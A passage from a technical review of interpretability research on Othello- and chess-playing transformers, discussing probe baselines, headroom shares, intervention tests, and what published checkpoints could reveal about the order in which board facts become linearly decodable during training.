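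Chess has no equivalent of O3 in Garg's study, but the untrained network is a rough substitute. Applying the formula to the F1 scores of Karvonen and colleagues, with random weights as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, gives (0.98 − 0.26)/0.74 = 0.97 for pieces and (0.96 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.78 for attacked squares. The gap of 0.02 between the raw scores grows to about 0.2. But random weights set a low floor, since a classifier given only the most recent move to each square would identify many more pieces correctly without learning anything about promotion or castling.

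Headroom shares are also unstable when headroom is small. After the moves C5, C4 and C3 in the earlier example, the board without flips is right on 62 of 64 squares. A probe that misreads one square has a share of 0.5, and one that misreads three has −0.5. Early positions are therefore a poor place to look for the onset of flips, and a test set with many early positions will give high raw scores from the start of training.

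The choice of test data can make a network appear to get worse. Garg's main experiment used transformers that estimate an average effect from several noisy studies. With the same weights but a different mix of studies, the probe's *R*², the share of variation it explains, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling, which is the most that anyone could have predicted from the data, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the headroom share rose from 0.78 to 0.82. In Othello the ceiling is 1 for any set of games, but the floor varies, so a curve across checkpoints needs the same test positions throughout.

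### Labels, layers and token positions

Comparing a probe's accuracy with a floor doesn't correct for the wrong labels. With black and white labels, a linear probe's curve would end below the O3 floor and never show the onset of flips. Switching to a nonlinear probe only partly solves the problem. Garg's nonlinear probe reached 89.2% with black and white labels, which is 45% of the way from the O3 floor to a perfect score, while Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes had come within 2% of a perfect score on the same network.

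Garg attributes such gaps to the amount of probe training data, about 4,700 positions per square, and treats the accuracies as lower bounds. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games available for their linear probes, which converged after about 100,000 training samples. With the smaller sample, the mine/yours probe's accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 98.6%. A probe needs more examples to learn a more complicated relation, and an accuracy curve based on too few would place the onset too late. If the network's representation of the board becomes simpler to read during training, the error from using too few examples will also differ between early and late checkpoints.

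The choice of layer raises a similar problem. Karvonen's best probes were at layer 6 of the 8-layer network and layer 12 of the 16-layer one, but the best layer may change during training. If the computation moved from layer 7 to layer 5, a curve for layer 5 alone would rise even though the network as a whole had not improved. Taking the best layer at each checkpoint avoids this, but picking the highest of eight noisy scores inflates the result slightly. Garg removed that bias by choosing the layer on one set of games and measuring accuracy on another.

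Token position matters most in chess, where a move takes several tokens. In the middle of a move, it is unclear whether a probe should find the board before the move or after it, so a curve averaged over all tokens would mix two targets. Karvonen and colleagues took activations only from the token just before White's move, and Balogh and Jelasity probed only the tokens that complete a move. In Othello every token is a complete move, but accuracy still varies over the game. Nanda and colleagues found that it drops towards the end, and could not tell whether the network fails to compute the late board or doesn't need it.

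Finally, researchers can train a new probe at every checkpoint or reuse one from another checkpoint, usually the last. A new probe tests whether a fact about the board is linearly readable at that point in training, while a probe reused from the last checkpoint tests whether the fact already lies along the directions that the finished network uses. If the new probe does well and the reused one fails, the network has the information but will later store it along different directions. If researchers plotted only the reused probe's accuracy, that change would look like a late gain in knowledge of the board.

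### Readable and used

Even a headroom share of 1 doesn't show whether the network uses the board state. Garg says explicitly that floors and ceilings don't test this. Researchers can test it with edits to the residual stream like those described earlier.

Nanda and colleagues changed the colours of discs and also erased discs, by pushing the residual stream towards "empty" for a square where a player had placed one. After an erasure, the network averaged 0.02 errors against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.73 without the edit. Both kinds of edit worked only when applied at enough layers. They suggest that later layers still have access to information written before the edit, or that the network repairs the damage. A failed edit at a single layer is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the board.

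Karvonen's chess edits were less precise. He deleted the piece the network was about to move, which is why so few of its moves were legal on the altered board without an edit. With the edit, 90.4% of the 8-layer network's moves were legal, slightly fewer than for the 16-layer network. Searching for the best edit strength for each position raised the rate to about 98%. But deleting a pawn on c2 also made the network's record of the other pawns less distinct, so the probe's direction for one piece overlaps with those for others.

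Balogh and Jelasity based their more sceptical conclusion on a different method, in which an adversary plays White and chooses legal moves designed to provoke an illegal reply. They tested 24 chess networks, each with 12 layers and 86 million weights, covering six collections of games with four training objectives per collection. One version of the adversary picks the move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another picks the move that makes the board probe as wrong as possible. If the network used the board that the probe reads to choose its moves, the second version should work well.

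Against the network trained on 10 million random games to predict the next token, the first strategy forced an illegal move in 97.2% of games. Attacking the probed board succeeded in 54.1%, less often than playing random legal moves, which succeeded in 67.3%. Balogh and Jelasity then checked the illegal moves produced by the attack on the probed board. If a wrong board had caused these moves, they should have been legal on that board, but only 14.4% were.

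They also compared the change to the last layer's vector that would improve the probe's prediction with the change that would improve the move prediction. The directions of these two changes were almost perpendicular in all 24 networks, with cosine distances between 0.966 and 1, where 1 is a right angle. Training the network and the probe together, which directly rewarded the network for storing the board, made almost no difference to the attacks.

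The conclusion applies to most of the networks, but those trained on only 500,000 games are exceptions. Between 26% and 58% of their illegal moves were legal on the probed board, so a wrong board may explain a good part of their errors. The low figures for networks trained on larger collections could also arise if a network tracks the board correctly and uses it, but makes mistakes in working out which moves are legal. Its illegal moves would then also be illegal on the probed board.

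The gradient result also depends on using the last layer, where the only step left is to turn the vector into token probabilities. If the network uses the board to find legal moves, it has to do so earlier. By the last layer, information about the board and about legal moves could lie in separate directions, even if the network had relied on the board two layers before. Karvonen's single-layer edits are consistent with this, since they worked best in the middle of the network. Balogh and Jelasity's tests don't rule out an effect at those middle layers, but they show that a readable board at the last layer doesn't prove the network uses it there.

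Their study also gives a reason to choose test games carefully. The network trained on 16 million Lichess games to predict the next token looked fairly robust when games began with openings from its training data, with the strongest attack succeeding about 39% of the time. The rate rose to 67% after 20 random opening moves and 86% after 60. So a network may follow the rules in familiar positions without having learned them in general, and a probe score from ordinary games wouldn't show this.

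The best way to test over training whether the network uses the board that a probe reads is to repeat the edits at each checkpoint. A researcher can train a fresh probe, use its directions to alter the network's internal board, and count how many of the moves it then predicts are legal on the altered board. This gives a second curve to compare with probe accuracy. If the two rise together, the network starts using the board at about the time a probe can read it. If accuracy rises first, the internal board exists for a while before it has much effect on the moves.

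The second curve needs a floor and a ceiling, because an early network makes illegal moves even without an edit. A natural floor is the share of unedited moves that are legal on the altered board, and a natural ceiling is the checkpoint's ordinary rate of legal moves. For Karvonen's finished 16-layer network, this gives (92.0 − 40.5)/(99.9 − 40.5) = 0.87. For the 8-layer network, it gives 0.84 when he edits several layers, 0.76 when he edits only the fifth and 0.03 when he edits only the last. At a checkpoint where only half the network's moves are legal, the floor and ceiling may be so close together that an edit can't show much. The network's use of its board representation is therefore hardest to measure early in training, where the order of learning is most in question.

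## Othello models measured during training

The main papers on Othello-GPT don't plot probe accuracy against training steps, and no other published study seems to, though a thesis, blog post or code repository may. Two projects from 2026 come closest. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn measured how each training update moved a small network towards its final internal representation of the board, but for Othello they report only totals over the whole run. In the MetaOthello project, Chawla and colleagues released networks saved at five points in training, but they don't state which of these they probed.

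### Curves over moves, layers and network sizes

Some Othello results look like training curves, but their horizontal axis is not training time. Li and colleagues study at what point in a game the network develops its record of a disc. They grouped squares by how many moves ago their contents last changed, and found a period of uncertainty around each change. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, so this uncertainty reflects how a trained network updates a square. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), by Hazineh and colleagues, compares Othello networks of different sizes, also using probes fitted after training.

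Training on a 6-by-6 board takes less compute, so it would suit a study that saves many checkpoints. The blog post *othello gpt 1* (2025) describes a network for this board with 8 layers and 6 million weights, whose top-ranked move is legal 99.97% of the time. One linear probe identifies empty squares with 99.99% accuracy, and another tells the mover's discs from the opponent's with 99.1% accuracy. The post reports probe accuracies by layer, not by training step. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) studies another 6-by-6 network, which has 99.62% legal-move accuracy.

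In the post, a probe for the squares captured by the latest move beats chance even on the vector that enters the first layer, before attention has brought in any earlier moves. The post suggests that each move's vector contains information about which discs that move tends to capture. A training curve for flipped squares could therefore be above chance before the network tracks the board at all.

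The post also found that the previous board is almost as readable as the current one. This ties the curve for flipped squares to the curve for owners. Take the viewpoint of the player now to move, and write +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". The opponent's latest move turns some discs from +1 to −1 and leaves the others alone, so for every disc that was already on the board

flipped = (previous value − current value) / 2

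The difference between the two boards is 1 for a flipped disc and 0 for any other. If both boards are linearly readable, a linear probe can find the flips by subtraction, even if the network doesn't represent flips separately. Flips could then become readable at the same checkpoint as ownership just because the probe can subtract.

### Training without a signal from later moves

Rofin and colleagues wanted to explain why networks store facts that they don't need for predicting the next token. They count an Othello disc as useful if changing its colour would change the set of legal next moves. A disc whose row, column and diagonals are all full is useless in this sense, because no empty square shares a line with it.

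They start from the ways in which training can shape the vector that a given layer produces at, say, move 20. The network uses this vector to predict move 21, so the loss on that prediction affects it. They call this direct learning. Attention heads at later moves also read the vector, so losses on later predictions affect it too, which they call pre-caching. Finally, the network applies the same weights at every move, so a computation that it learns at move 35 also runs at move 20. They call this circuit sharing. The gradient of the loss is exactly the sum of these parts:

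∇*L* = ∇*L*(direct) + ∇*L*(pre-cached) + ∇*L*(shared)

Rofin and colleagues remove the pre-cached part with "myopic" training, a method from earlier work on language models. Attention heads at later moves can still read the vector at move 20, but the gradient doesn't flow back along that path. The loss at move 30 therefore can't train the network to store information at move 20 for use ten moves later.

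Myopic training can lower accuracy even on a simpler task. A two-layer network reads ten random tokens and then has to output the token that most often followed "A". It can do this by marking every token that comes right after an "A" in the first layer and collecting the marked tokens in the second. The marks don't help predict the random tokens themselves, so myopic training doesn't reward making them. Over ten training runs, ordinary networks averaged 99% accuracy on the first answer token and myopic ones averaged 76%.

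Othello also requires layers to build on earlier results, but the board at move 20 helps predict move 21 as well as later moves. Myopic training should therefore weaken the network's record of the board without removing it. Rofin and colleagues tested this on networks with 6 layers and vectors of 256 numbers. They trained on 5.12 million random games, each seen once, in 5,000 batches of 1,024.

The loss and accuracy curves span training but measure only move prediction. The myopic network trained much less stably and never reached the ordinary network's performance. Linear probes also recovered the board much less well from it. The probes were used only on the finished networks, so they can't show whether the myopic network was slower to form a board or formed a poor one from the start. The weaker board and the worse move predictions could each contribute to the other, and each kind of network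 was trained only once.

### Correlation instead of accuracy

The probe scores in this study are Pearson correlations, not accuracies. Rofin and colleagues label each square 1 for the mover's disc, −1 for the opponent's and 0 for empty, fit a linear regression to those numbers, and correlate the predicted values with the true ones. Imprecise predictions lower the correlation even if the nearest label is always right. For example, a probe might predict 0.6, 1.4, 0.4, −0.4, −0.6 and −1.4 for six squares whose true values are 1, 1, 0, 0, −1 and −1. Every prediction is closest to the correct label, so the accuracy is 100%, but the correlation is 0.90.

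Rofin and colleagues also attribute their lower scores to their smaller network and to counting empty squares. Counting empty squares doesn't explain why their scores are lower than the 99.6% reported by Nanda and colleagues, who also counted empty squares.

The choice of score matters even more for a training curve. If a network represents only which squares are occupied, and "mine" and "yours" are equally common, the best numerical prediction for an occupied square is 0. The correct value for an empty square is also 0, so the predictions never vary and show no correlation with the truth. The first invented checkpoint in the previous section, which has 73% accuracy, would have a correlation of about zero. A correlation curve of this kind would therefore show almost no sign that the network had learned occupancy.

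### Adding up the training updates

Rofin and colleagues also devised a way to follow the board record through training. They trained the network once, fitted probes to the finished version and kept the probe directions. Then they trained it again from the same starting weights, with the games in the same order, so that the second run repeated the first. At every batch, they compared the current network with the finished one using the mismatch

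*R* = ½(*w*·*x*ₜ − *w*·*x*\*)²

where *w* is the probe direction for a square, *x*ₜ the current residual stream and *x*\* the final one. They estimated how much direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing each reduced the mismatch, and summed the results over the run. To save computation, they did this for the 16 central squares and every fourth move.

| Source of the training signal (95% intervals for total influence, from Rofin and colleagues) | Useful discs | Useless discs |
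|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Positive values mean that the signal moved the network towards its final record. Direct learning clearly helped with useful discs but had no detectable effect on useless ones. The network still learned the useless discs, through circuit sharing and, to a smaller extent, pre-caching. Probes on the finished network read useful discs better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. There was only one training run, so the intervals don't cover differences between runs.

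These totals suggest that useful discs could become readable earlier in training, since they receive a stronger signal, but totals don't measure when the improvement happened. The two kinds of disc could improve by different amounts on the same schedule, or one could improve mostly at the start of training and the other mostly at the end. A training curve averaged over all discs would hide any such difference.

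The repeated run produced a mismatch value for every batch, which would have been enough for a curve with 5,000 points. Rofin and colleagues plot influence over training only for a small language model trained on children's stories, where pre-caching begins to affect one feature partway through training. An Othello version of that plot would have the same limits as a probe taken from the last checkpoint and reused on earlier ones.

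### The MetaOthello checkpoints

Chawla and colleagues released seven networks with the same shape as Othello-GPT, four trained on one game each and three on a mixture of two. According to their model card, each comes with weights saved after epochs 1, 5, 50, 150 and 250. New probes can be trained on these saved weights to measure how probe accuracy changes during training. An epoch is one pass through the training games, or about 4,900 updates with 20 million games and batches of 4,096.

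| Checkpoint of a single-game network | Games processed | Updates, calculated from the batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 20 million | 4,900 |
| Epoch 5 | 100 million | 24,400 |
| Epoch 50 | 1 billion | 244,000 |
| Epoch 150 | 3 billion | 732,000 |
| Epoch 250 | 5 billion | 1,221,000 |

The mixed networks have twice as many games per epoch, so their first checkpoint comes after about 9,800 updates.

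The first MetaOthello checkpoint was saved after 4,900 updates. If occupied squares and disc owners are both readable by then, the checkpoints can't show which became readable first. This is a serious concern because the smaller network trained by Rofin and colleagues formed a partly readable board within 5,000 updates, after about a quarter as many games as the MetaOthello network had seen by its first checkpoint. However, Rofin and colleagues used a learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, of 0.001, while Chawla and colleagues raised theirs to 0.00005 over the first 1,000 updates. The MetaOthello network could therefore have learned less by its first checkpoint than its number of games suggests.

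Later checkpoints are much further apart, with about 220,000 updates between epochs 5 and 50. If the headroom share for owners rose from near 0 to near 1 between those two checkpoints, the rise could have taken 5,000 updates or all 220,000. The last two checkpoints probably add little, since Chawla and colleagues say training converged well before epoch 250.

The release also includes linear probes that classify squares as mine, yours or empty. There are eight probe files, one per layer, for each game that a network learned. The file names give the game and layer but not the epoch. The probes most likely belong to the last checkpoint, because the examples on the model card load epoch 250 and the paper describes networks trained for 250 epochs, but neither source confirms this. Running the probes on all five checkpoints would help settle the question, though epochs 150 and 250 may be too similar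 to tell apart.

Training new probes for every checkpoint would take a lot of storage. Chawla and colleagues used 100,000 games for each set of probes, and storing the residual streams for all their networks took more than a terabyte. Saving extra checkpoints takes much less, at about 101 megabytes each. A new run that saved its weights after 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to 4,096 updates, would cover the missing first epoch with 13 files, or about 1.3 gigabytes.

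Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once, always with random seed 42, but the Iago variant partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs. Iago has the same rules as Othello but assigns the tokens to different squares. Shuffling the tokens doesn't make the game easier or harder to learn, because they are only index numbers and the network starts with random vectors for them. The Othello and Iago networks are therefore in effect two runs of the same learning problem. If new probes showed that the order of learning differed between the two networks, that order would depend on chance. Finding the same order in both would be weaker evidence that the order is fixed.

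### What altered flip rules could reveal

Two MetaOthello variants change what happens to trapped discs. One of them, NoMidFlip, has the same starting position and test for legal moves as Othello, but flips only the discs at the two ends of a trapped line. If a player with a disc on F4 plays B4 and traps C4, D4 and E4, all three change colour in Othello, but D4 keeps its colour in NoMidFlip. The two rules have the same effect when a trapped line has one or two discs.

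Which squares are occupied depends on past moves in the same way under both rules, so the probe accuracy curves for occupancy should be similar. Middle discs such as D4 are more informative. If a network first learns that everything between two of the mover's discs flips, the NoMidFlip network should get the end discs right but the middle ones wrong at an early checkpoint. If it learns the position of each disc in the line from the start, accuracy on both groups should improve together. A researcher could test these expectations by scoring new probes separately on end and middle discs.

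The trained networks' results suggest that the altered rule is slightly harder. Chawla and colleagues score move prediction from 0 for uniform guessing to 1 for the ideal probabilities. The Othello network scored 0.995 and the NoMidFlip network 0.988. In the network trained on both games, the feed-forward part of layer 4 adds a signal on squares whose contents differ between the two rules, and almost none elsewhere. The strength of this signal has a correlation of 0.975 with how often a square's contents differ between the rules. Measuring this signal at each checkpoint could show when the network starts to distinguish the two flip rules, which it can't do from occupied squares alone.

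DelFlank changes more, because trapped discs disappear instead of flipping. A disc therefore keeps its colour for as long as it stays on the board, and its owner is whoever last played on that square. Determining whether the disc is still there is harder. If board facts become readable in order of how much computation they need, empty squares should no longer become readable first, as they do in Othello, and the owner of a disc that is still on the board should become easy to read.

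Comparing the two networks couldn't show that deletion alone caused such a change, because DelFlank also starts with its discs spread across the board and allows any move next to one of the mover's own discs. These differences make legal moves easier to find and change which positions occur in the training data. The DelFlank network's final prediction score of 0.997 is slightly above the Othello network's, so the game as a whole isn't harder to learn. NoMidFlip is a cleaner test of when a network learns flips, although its altered discs also change later play.

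For the network trained on both Othello and DelFlank, the Othello probes at layer 5 were about 99% accurate on move lists legal in both games, but the DelFlank probes reached only 67%. Such lists almost never come from DelFlank after the first few moves. Out of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to remain legal in Othello at move 5 and only 19 at move 10. They describe the network as choosing the Othello board and letting the other one degrade. This describes the network after training, and only probes at earlier checkpoints could show whether it once represented the DelFlank board more accurately for these games.

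## Chess models measured during training

Karvonen has released 31 checkpoints from a single training run of an 8-layer network trained on games by the chess engine Stockfish, so that others could examine how concepts such as the state of the board emerge during training. No published study seems to report probe results from them. The closest chess results either vary something other than training time, such as the network's depth or the number of games, or come from a network that is given the board position directly and so doesn't need to track it.

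### Thirty-one checkpoints from one run

*A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, the blog post that preceded Karvonen's paper, describes a set of 5 million Stockfish games. The engine played White at a superhuman strength of 3200 on the Elo rating scale, against versions of itself rated between 1300 and 3200. At the end of training on these games, a probe could correctly read 99.2% of squares from a 16-layer network. The 8-layer run with the 31 checkpoints presumably used the same games.

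The post's only comparison across training time is of how well the network plays, not how well it represents the board. After a day of training, a network with 50 million weights played at about 1300 Elo, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. Karvonen trained one network for a few more days, and it reached 1500 Elo. The legal-move rate could hardly rise further, so the later gain probably came from choosing better moves. The network's representation of the board may also have become more accurate during those days without affecting the legal-move rate.

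The description of the 31 checkpoints doesn't list the training step at which each was saved. Karvonen trained his other networks for 600,000 steps. If this run was equally long and he saved checkpoints at even intervals, they are about 20,000 steps apart.

Because the best layer to probe may change during training, measuring accuracy across training would take new probes at all eight layers of every checkpoint, or 248 sets. The best layer also differs between finished networks. Karvonen found that an 8-layer network computes a 98% accurate board by layer 5, while a 16-layer network doesn't compute an accurate one until layer 11. He concludes that the network computes many things in parallel and doesn't finish the board as soon as it can.

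Researchers can also use checkpoints to match two training runs by loss before comparing them. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes chess networks trained on games without checks, then tested on how they reply to one. It compares each with an ordinary network at the checkpoint where the two networks' losses on moves before the first check are closest, so that a difference between them doesn't simply reflect more training. These tests measure which reply a network prefers, not probe accuracy, but the same matching would work for probe curves from runs with different batch sizes or game collections.

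### Probes for deeper networks

*ChessGPT Board Probes* (2024) is a public collection of linear probes for five chess networks. Three of the networks have vectors of 512 numbers and 16, 24 or 36 layers, and the other two have 16 layers and wider vectors. The probes read the board at the dot after a move number. They are 65% to 71% accurate on networks with random weights and 75% to 99% accurate in the later layers of the trained networks.

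The "clear learning progression" in the collection's description refers to accuracy rising from earlier to later layers, not over the course of training. The only iteration count in the file names of the probes for trained networks is 600,000, so these probes don't cover a series of checkpoints.

The collection is weak evidence even about finished networks. It lists no author, its suggested citation contains a placeholder, and no published study behind it has been found. The description doesn't identify the network or layer behind each score, and probes for the last 12 layers of the 36-layer network are missing. The reported accuracies range from 75% to 99%. Measured against a floor of 71%, those are headroom shares of 0.14 and 0.97, so the scores run from slightly above the baseline to nearly perfect.

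The baseline is at least plausible. Karvonen's blog post reports 70.8% for a random 8-layer network and 70.6% for a random 16-layer one, while his later paper reports about 75% for both. These two versions of the same project differ by about four points, as much as the gap between 71% and 75% in the anonymous collection.

### Asking the network where a piece is

Toshniwal and colleagues tested board knowledge without probes, by having the network complete a move. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, for example, it is White's turn, and White has a bishop on f1. If the researcher adds the token f1, the network should predict a square the bishop can reach (e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6). A prediction of g1 would suggest that the network doesn't represent the piece as a bishop.

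In the reverse test, the prompt names a piece type and the network has to give the square of a piece of that type. Ordinary UCI has no tokens for piece types, so the training games included piece letters before a random 15% or 25% of moves. The move history at test time contains no such letters. In the same position, the prompt N for knight should produce b1 or f3.

Separate networks were trained on 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 games. Each was tested on 1,000 positions between 51 and 100 moves into a game, and the tests left out pawns. The results below are for prompts based on the piece that actually moved next.

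| Training games (accuracy in %, from Toshniwal and colleagues) | Piece location, trained with piece letters | Legal destination, trained with piece letters | Legal destination, plain UCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 91.3 | 88.4 | 74.0 |
| 50,000 | 98.2 | 94.9 | 92.9 |
| 200,000 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.7 |

At every training size, the networks located pieces more accurately than they predicted legal destinations. Lucky guesses can't explain this, because a destination prompt averages about five correct answers, while a location prompt usually has one or two. The gap was wider for other pieces that could have moved. The network trained on 15,000 games located them 89.3% of the time but gave a legal destination 80.4% of the time.

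This fits the expectation that a network must represent where pieces stand before it can compute where they can go. However, the two prompts also differ in other ways. A location prompt supplies the piece type, and the network passes by locating any one piece of that type that can move. A destination prompt supplies only a square, so the network has to identify the piece on it and determine which squares are blocked.

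The piece letters raised the share of legal destinations from 74.0% to 88.4% with 15,000 training games but made almost no difference with 200,000. Toshniwal and colleagues analyzed the errors and found that the letters reduced mistakes in tracking pieces. With little data, much of the difficulty seems to be tracking the pieces rather than learning how they move.

### Legal moves and readable boards

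Balogh and Jelasity provide a second comparison by number of training games, this time with linear probes on the last layer. The table below covers the six networks in their study that learned only to predict the next token. Each network went through its games three times. Because more than half of a chessboard is usually empty, the table also gives the accuracy on squares that hold a piece or where the probe predicts one.

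| Training games (accuracy in %, from Balogh and Jelasity) | All squares | Squares with pieces | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 84 | 60 | 96.3 |
| 2 million random | 92 | 79 | 99.1 |
| 10 million random | 96 | 88 | 99.9 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 90 | 75 | 96.4 |
| 8 million Stockfish | 96 | 89 | 99.8 |
| 16 million Lichess | 97 | 92 | 99.9 |

With 500,000 random games, 96.3% of the network's moves are legal, even though the probe classifies only 60% of occupied squares correctly. A legal move requires information about only one of the network's own pieces and the squares around it, and the network can move a piece whose position is clear. The probe, however, is scored on every piece, including those that haven't moved for 40 moves.

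Probe accuracy and legal-move rate are only loosely connected, as a second set of networks shows. Balogh and Jelasity trained a network on the same 500,000 random games but also rewarded it for making the board readable. Its accuracy on squares with pieces was 95%, up from 60% for the first network, while its legal-move rate was slightly lower, at 96.1%. The first network's low accuracy therefore doesn't mean that 500,000 games are too few to learn the board. Training only on move prediction did little to make the network keep a readable copy of the board in its last layer.

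The legal-move rate is therefore a poor substitute for measuring probe accuracy across training, because it could level off while probes were still getting much better at reading the board.

Two features of these probes probably lower the scores. They use white and black labels at every move, and Karvonen found that a linear chess probe with such labels was only 86% accurate. They also favour empty squares, which hides errors late in the game, when few pieces remain. Giving occupied squares more weight in probe training improved accuracy on them only slightly.

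Probe accuracy on squares with pieces is 15 points higher for the network trained on 500,000 high-quality games than for the one trained on 500,000 random games, although their legal-move rates are almost equal. Game length may explain part of the gap, because probe accuracy on pieces falls as a game goes on and the random games are longer. They average 97 moves, counting each player's moves separately, compared with 75 for the high-quality games.

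### Why more games are not more training time

Each row in both tables comes from a separate, fully trained network, so the rows don't show one network improving during training. A checkpoint partway through a long run differs from a fully trained network in several ways.

Toshniwal and colleagues trained for up to ten passes through the data, with 60 games per update. The network trained on 15,000 games therefore had at most 2,500 updates, and the one trained on 200,000 had at most about 33,300. In both runs, the learning rate rose during the first tenth of training and then fell steadily. At update 2,500, the small run had finished and its learning rate was at its lowest, while the large run's was still rising. By then, the small run had used each of its 15,000 games ten times, and the large run had used 150,000 different games once each.

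Training repeatedly on a small set of games encourages memorisation, which would be much less of a problem for an early checkpoint trained on fresh games. With 15,000 games, a 24-layer network gave legal destinations 67.8% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the standard 12-layer network. With 200,000 games, the larger network was slightly better, at 98.2% against 97.7%. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this reversal to overfitting, in which a large network fits the particular games in a small training set too closely. A low score in the first row may therefore reflect too little variety in the games rather than too little training.

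Balogh and Jelasity's networks also receive more updates when they are trained on more games. Three passes in batches of 512 take about 2,900 updates for 500,000 games and 58,600 for 10 million, so their results can't separate the effect of more varied games from that of more updates. A researcher could separate the two by training a network on 500,000 games for 58,600 updates and comparing it with the network trained on 10 million games.

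These results still give a rough idea of what the 31 public checkpoints might show. Karvonen's networks process 2 million strings in 20,000 steps of 100 strings each. The network that Toshniwal and colleagues trained on 200,000 games also read at most 2 million games, counting repeats, and located the prompted pieces without error. If the public checkpoints are evenly spaced, the first one after the start could already represent the board almost completely.

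The probe results suggest slower learning. Balogh and Jelasity trained a network with the same basic architecture on 500,000 high-quality games from the same database, or 1.5 million games counting repeats. Its probe classified only 75% of occupied squares correctly. However, the network made less than a tenth as many updates, and probing the whole board at the last layer is a harder test than prompting for one piece. Whether the first checkpoint would come too late to show the order of learning therefore depends partly on the test. Karvonen's use of character-by-character PGN adds further uncertainty.

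### Learning the rules with the board in view

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) published measurements across training for a different kind of chess network. Their transformer, with 16 layers and about 270 million weights, was trained for 10 million updates to predict Stockfish's preferred move in 525 million positions.

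The network's input is the board itself, written in FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation), a line of text that lists the contents of every square, followed by whose turn it is, the castling rights and any possible en passant capture. Because the network doesn't see the earlier moves, it can't tell that a position has occurred before, and it often drifts into draws by repetition. Its training curves show how a network learns to apply the rules to a known board, but not how one learns to track the board from moves.

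Mészáros and colleagues report that the network first learned to move its own pieces, then to choose a legal move, and finally to give high probability to legal moves as a whole. Most of the change happened in the first million updates, or about half a pass through the data at 256 positions per update.

The evidence for the first stage is a single puzzle with Black to move. At the start of training, the network spreads its probability almost evenly over all moves. Midway through, it concentrates the probability on Black's pieces but gives little to a pawn on f7 that can't move. At the end, nearly all the probability is on one knight.

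The evidence for the other two stages comes from 1,000 familiar puzzles and 1,000 unfamiliar ones, which have piece combinations left out of the training data, such as three white queens. One curve shows how often the network's top choice is legal, and another shows the total probability it gives to all legal moves. The top choice became legal first on the familiar puzzles and then on the unfamiliar ones. The total probability rose later, again first on the familiar puzzles.

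Part of this order follows from the definitions. Every legal move is a move by one of the player's own pieces, so at any checkpoint

*P*(move by own piece) ≥ *P*(legal move)

Every legal move is a move by one of the network's own pieces, so the network can't put more probability on legal moves than on moves by its own pieces. Similarly, if almost all of the probability is on legal moves, the top choice will nearly always be legal, but a legal top choice may have a probability of only 10%. The curves could therefore hardly have appeared in the reverse order, so only the distance between them is informative, and for the first stage that distance is based on one position.

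The two measures also start from different baselines. The network chooses among 1,968 possible moves, of which about 30 are legal in a typical position, so a network that spread its probability evenly would put 1.5% on legal moves. A player with 12 pieces occupies 12 of the 64 squares, so the same network would put roughly 19% on moves by that player's own pieces. As with probe scores, a fair comparison would have to account for these different baselines.

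Mészáros and colleagues also tested one piece type at a time, on boards containing only that type and the two kings. They measured what share of the probability the network assigned to that piece's moves went to legal moves. They describe the network as learning the movement rules gradually. The finished network made only four illegal moves on the 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, all with pinned pieces.

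A network given the board position would be a useful comparison for one trained on move lists, because its illegal moves could come only from misapplying the rules. A move-list network can also make an illegal move because it has tracked the board incorrectly. If researchers trained both on the same games and saved checkpoints at the same updates, the difference between their legal-move curves would roughly measure how much the need to track the board lowers the move-list network's legal-move rate.

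### Networks trained to output the board

Networks can also be trained to track the board without predicting moves. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks on 10 million Lichess games to output the full position after every move. They compared a transformer with three recurrent designs, which carry a running summary of the game from move to move. The networks ranged from about 3 million to 43 million weights. A position counts as correct only if the network is right about all 64 squares and 11 other labels, including whose turn it is, the castling rights and the move counters.

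These networks received the correct board as a training signal, so their results can't show when a network learns the board from move prediction alone. The results also compare network sizes, not checkpoints. The two smallest transformers did clearly worse than the recurrent networks, but at six layers and around 40 million weights, all four designs got the board entirely right in 99.95% to 99.99% of positions from human games.

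The designs differed more clearly on random legal games of the same lengths, scoring between 96.60% and 99.03%. When the random games ran to their full length, one network's score fell from 98.71% to 61.19%. A study of the 31 Stockfish checkpoints would therefore need random test games as well as ordinary ones.

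## Whether board facts become decodable in a fixed order

Board facts become decodable in a fixed order if ranking them by onset gives the same result in every training run, whatever the random seed, network size or collection of games. A fact's onset is the first checkpoint at which its headroom share reaches one half. For an Othello position, the ranked facts might be which squares are occupied, who owns each disc, and which discs the latest move flipped.

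The order could also be fixed only under some conditions. It could hold across seeds but change with network size, or hold for random games but not human ones. It could also depend on the chosen level, since one fact may be first to reach a share of 0.5 and another first to reach 0.9. If two facts have their onsets at the same checkpoint, their order is unknown.

A single run can't show that the order is fixed. Three facts have six possible rankings, so if each ranking were equally likely, *n* runs would all produce the same ranking with probability (1/6)^(*n*−1), which is 1/36 for three runs. For two facts the probability is (1/2)^(*n*−1), which is about 3% for six runs.

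### Order in steps and order in loss

Within one run, loss mostly falls as training goes on, so sorting onsets by step or by loss gives nearly the same ranking. The choice between step and loss matters more when comparing runs. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal measure progress by background loss, the average prediction error on held-out games, excluding positions that test a particular skill. They report it in nats, the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms.

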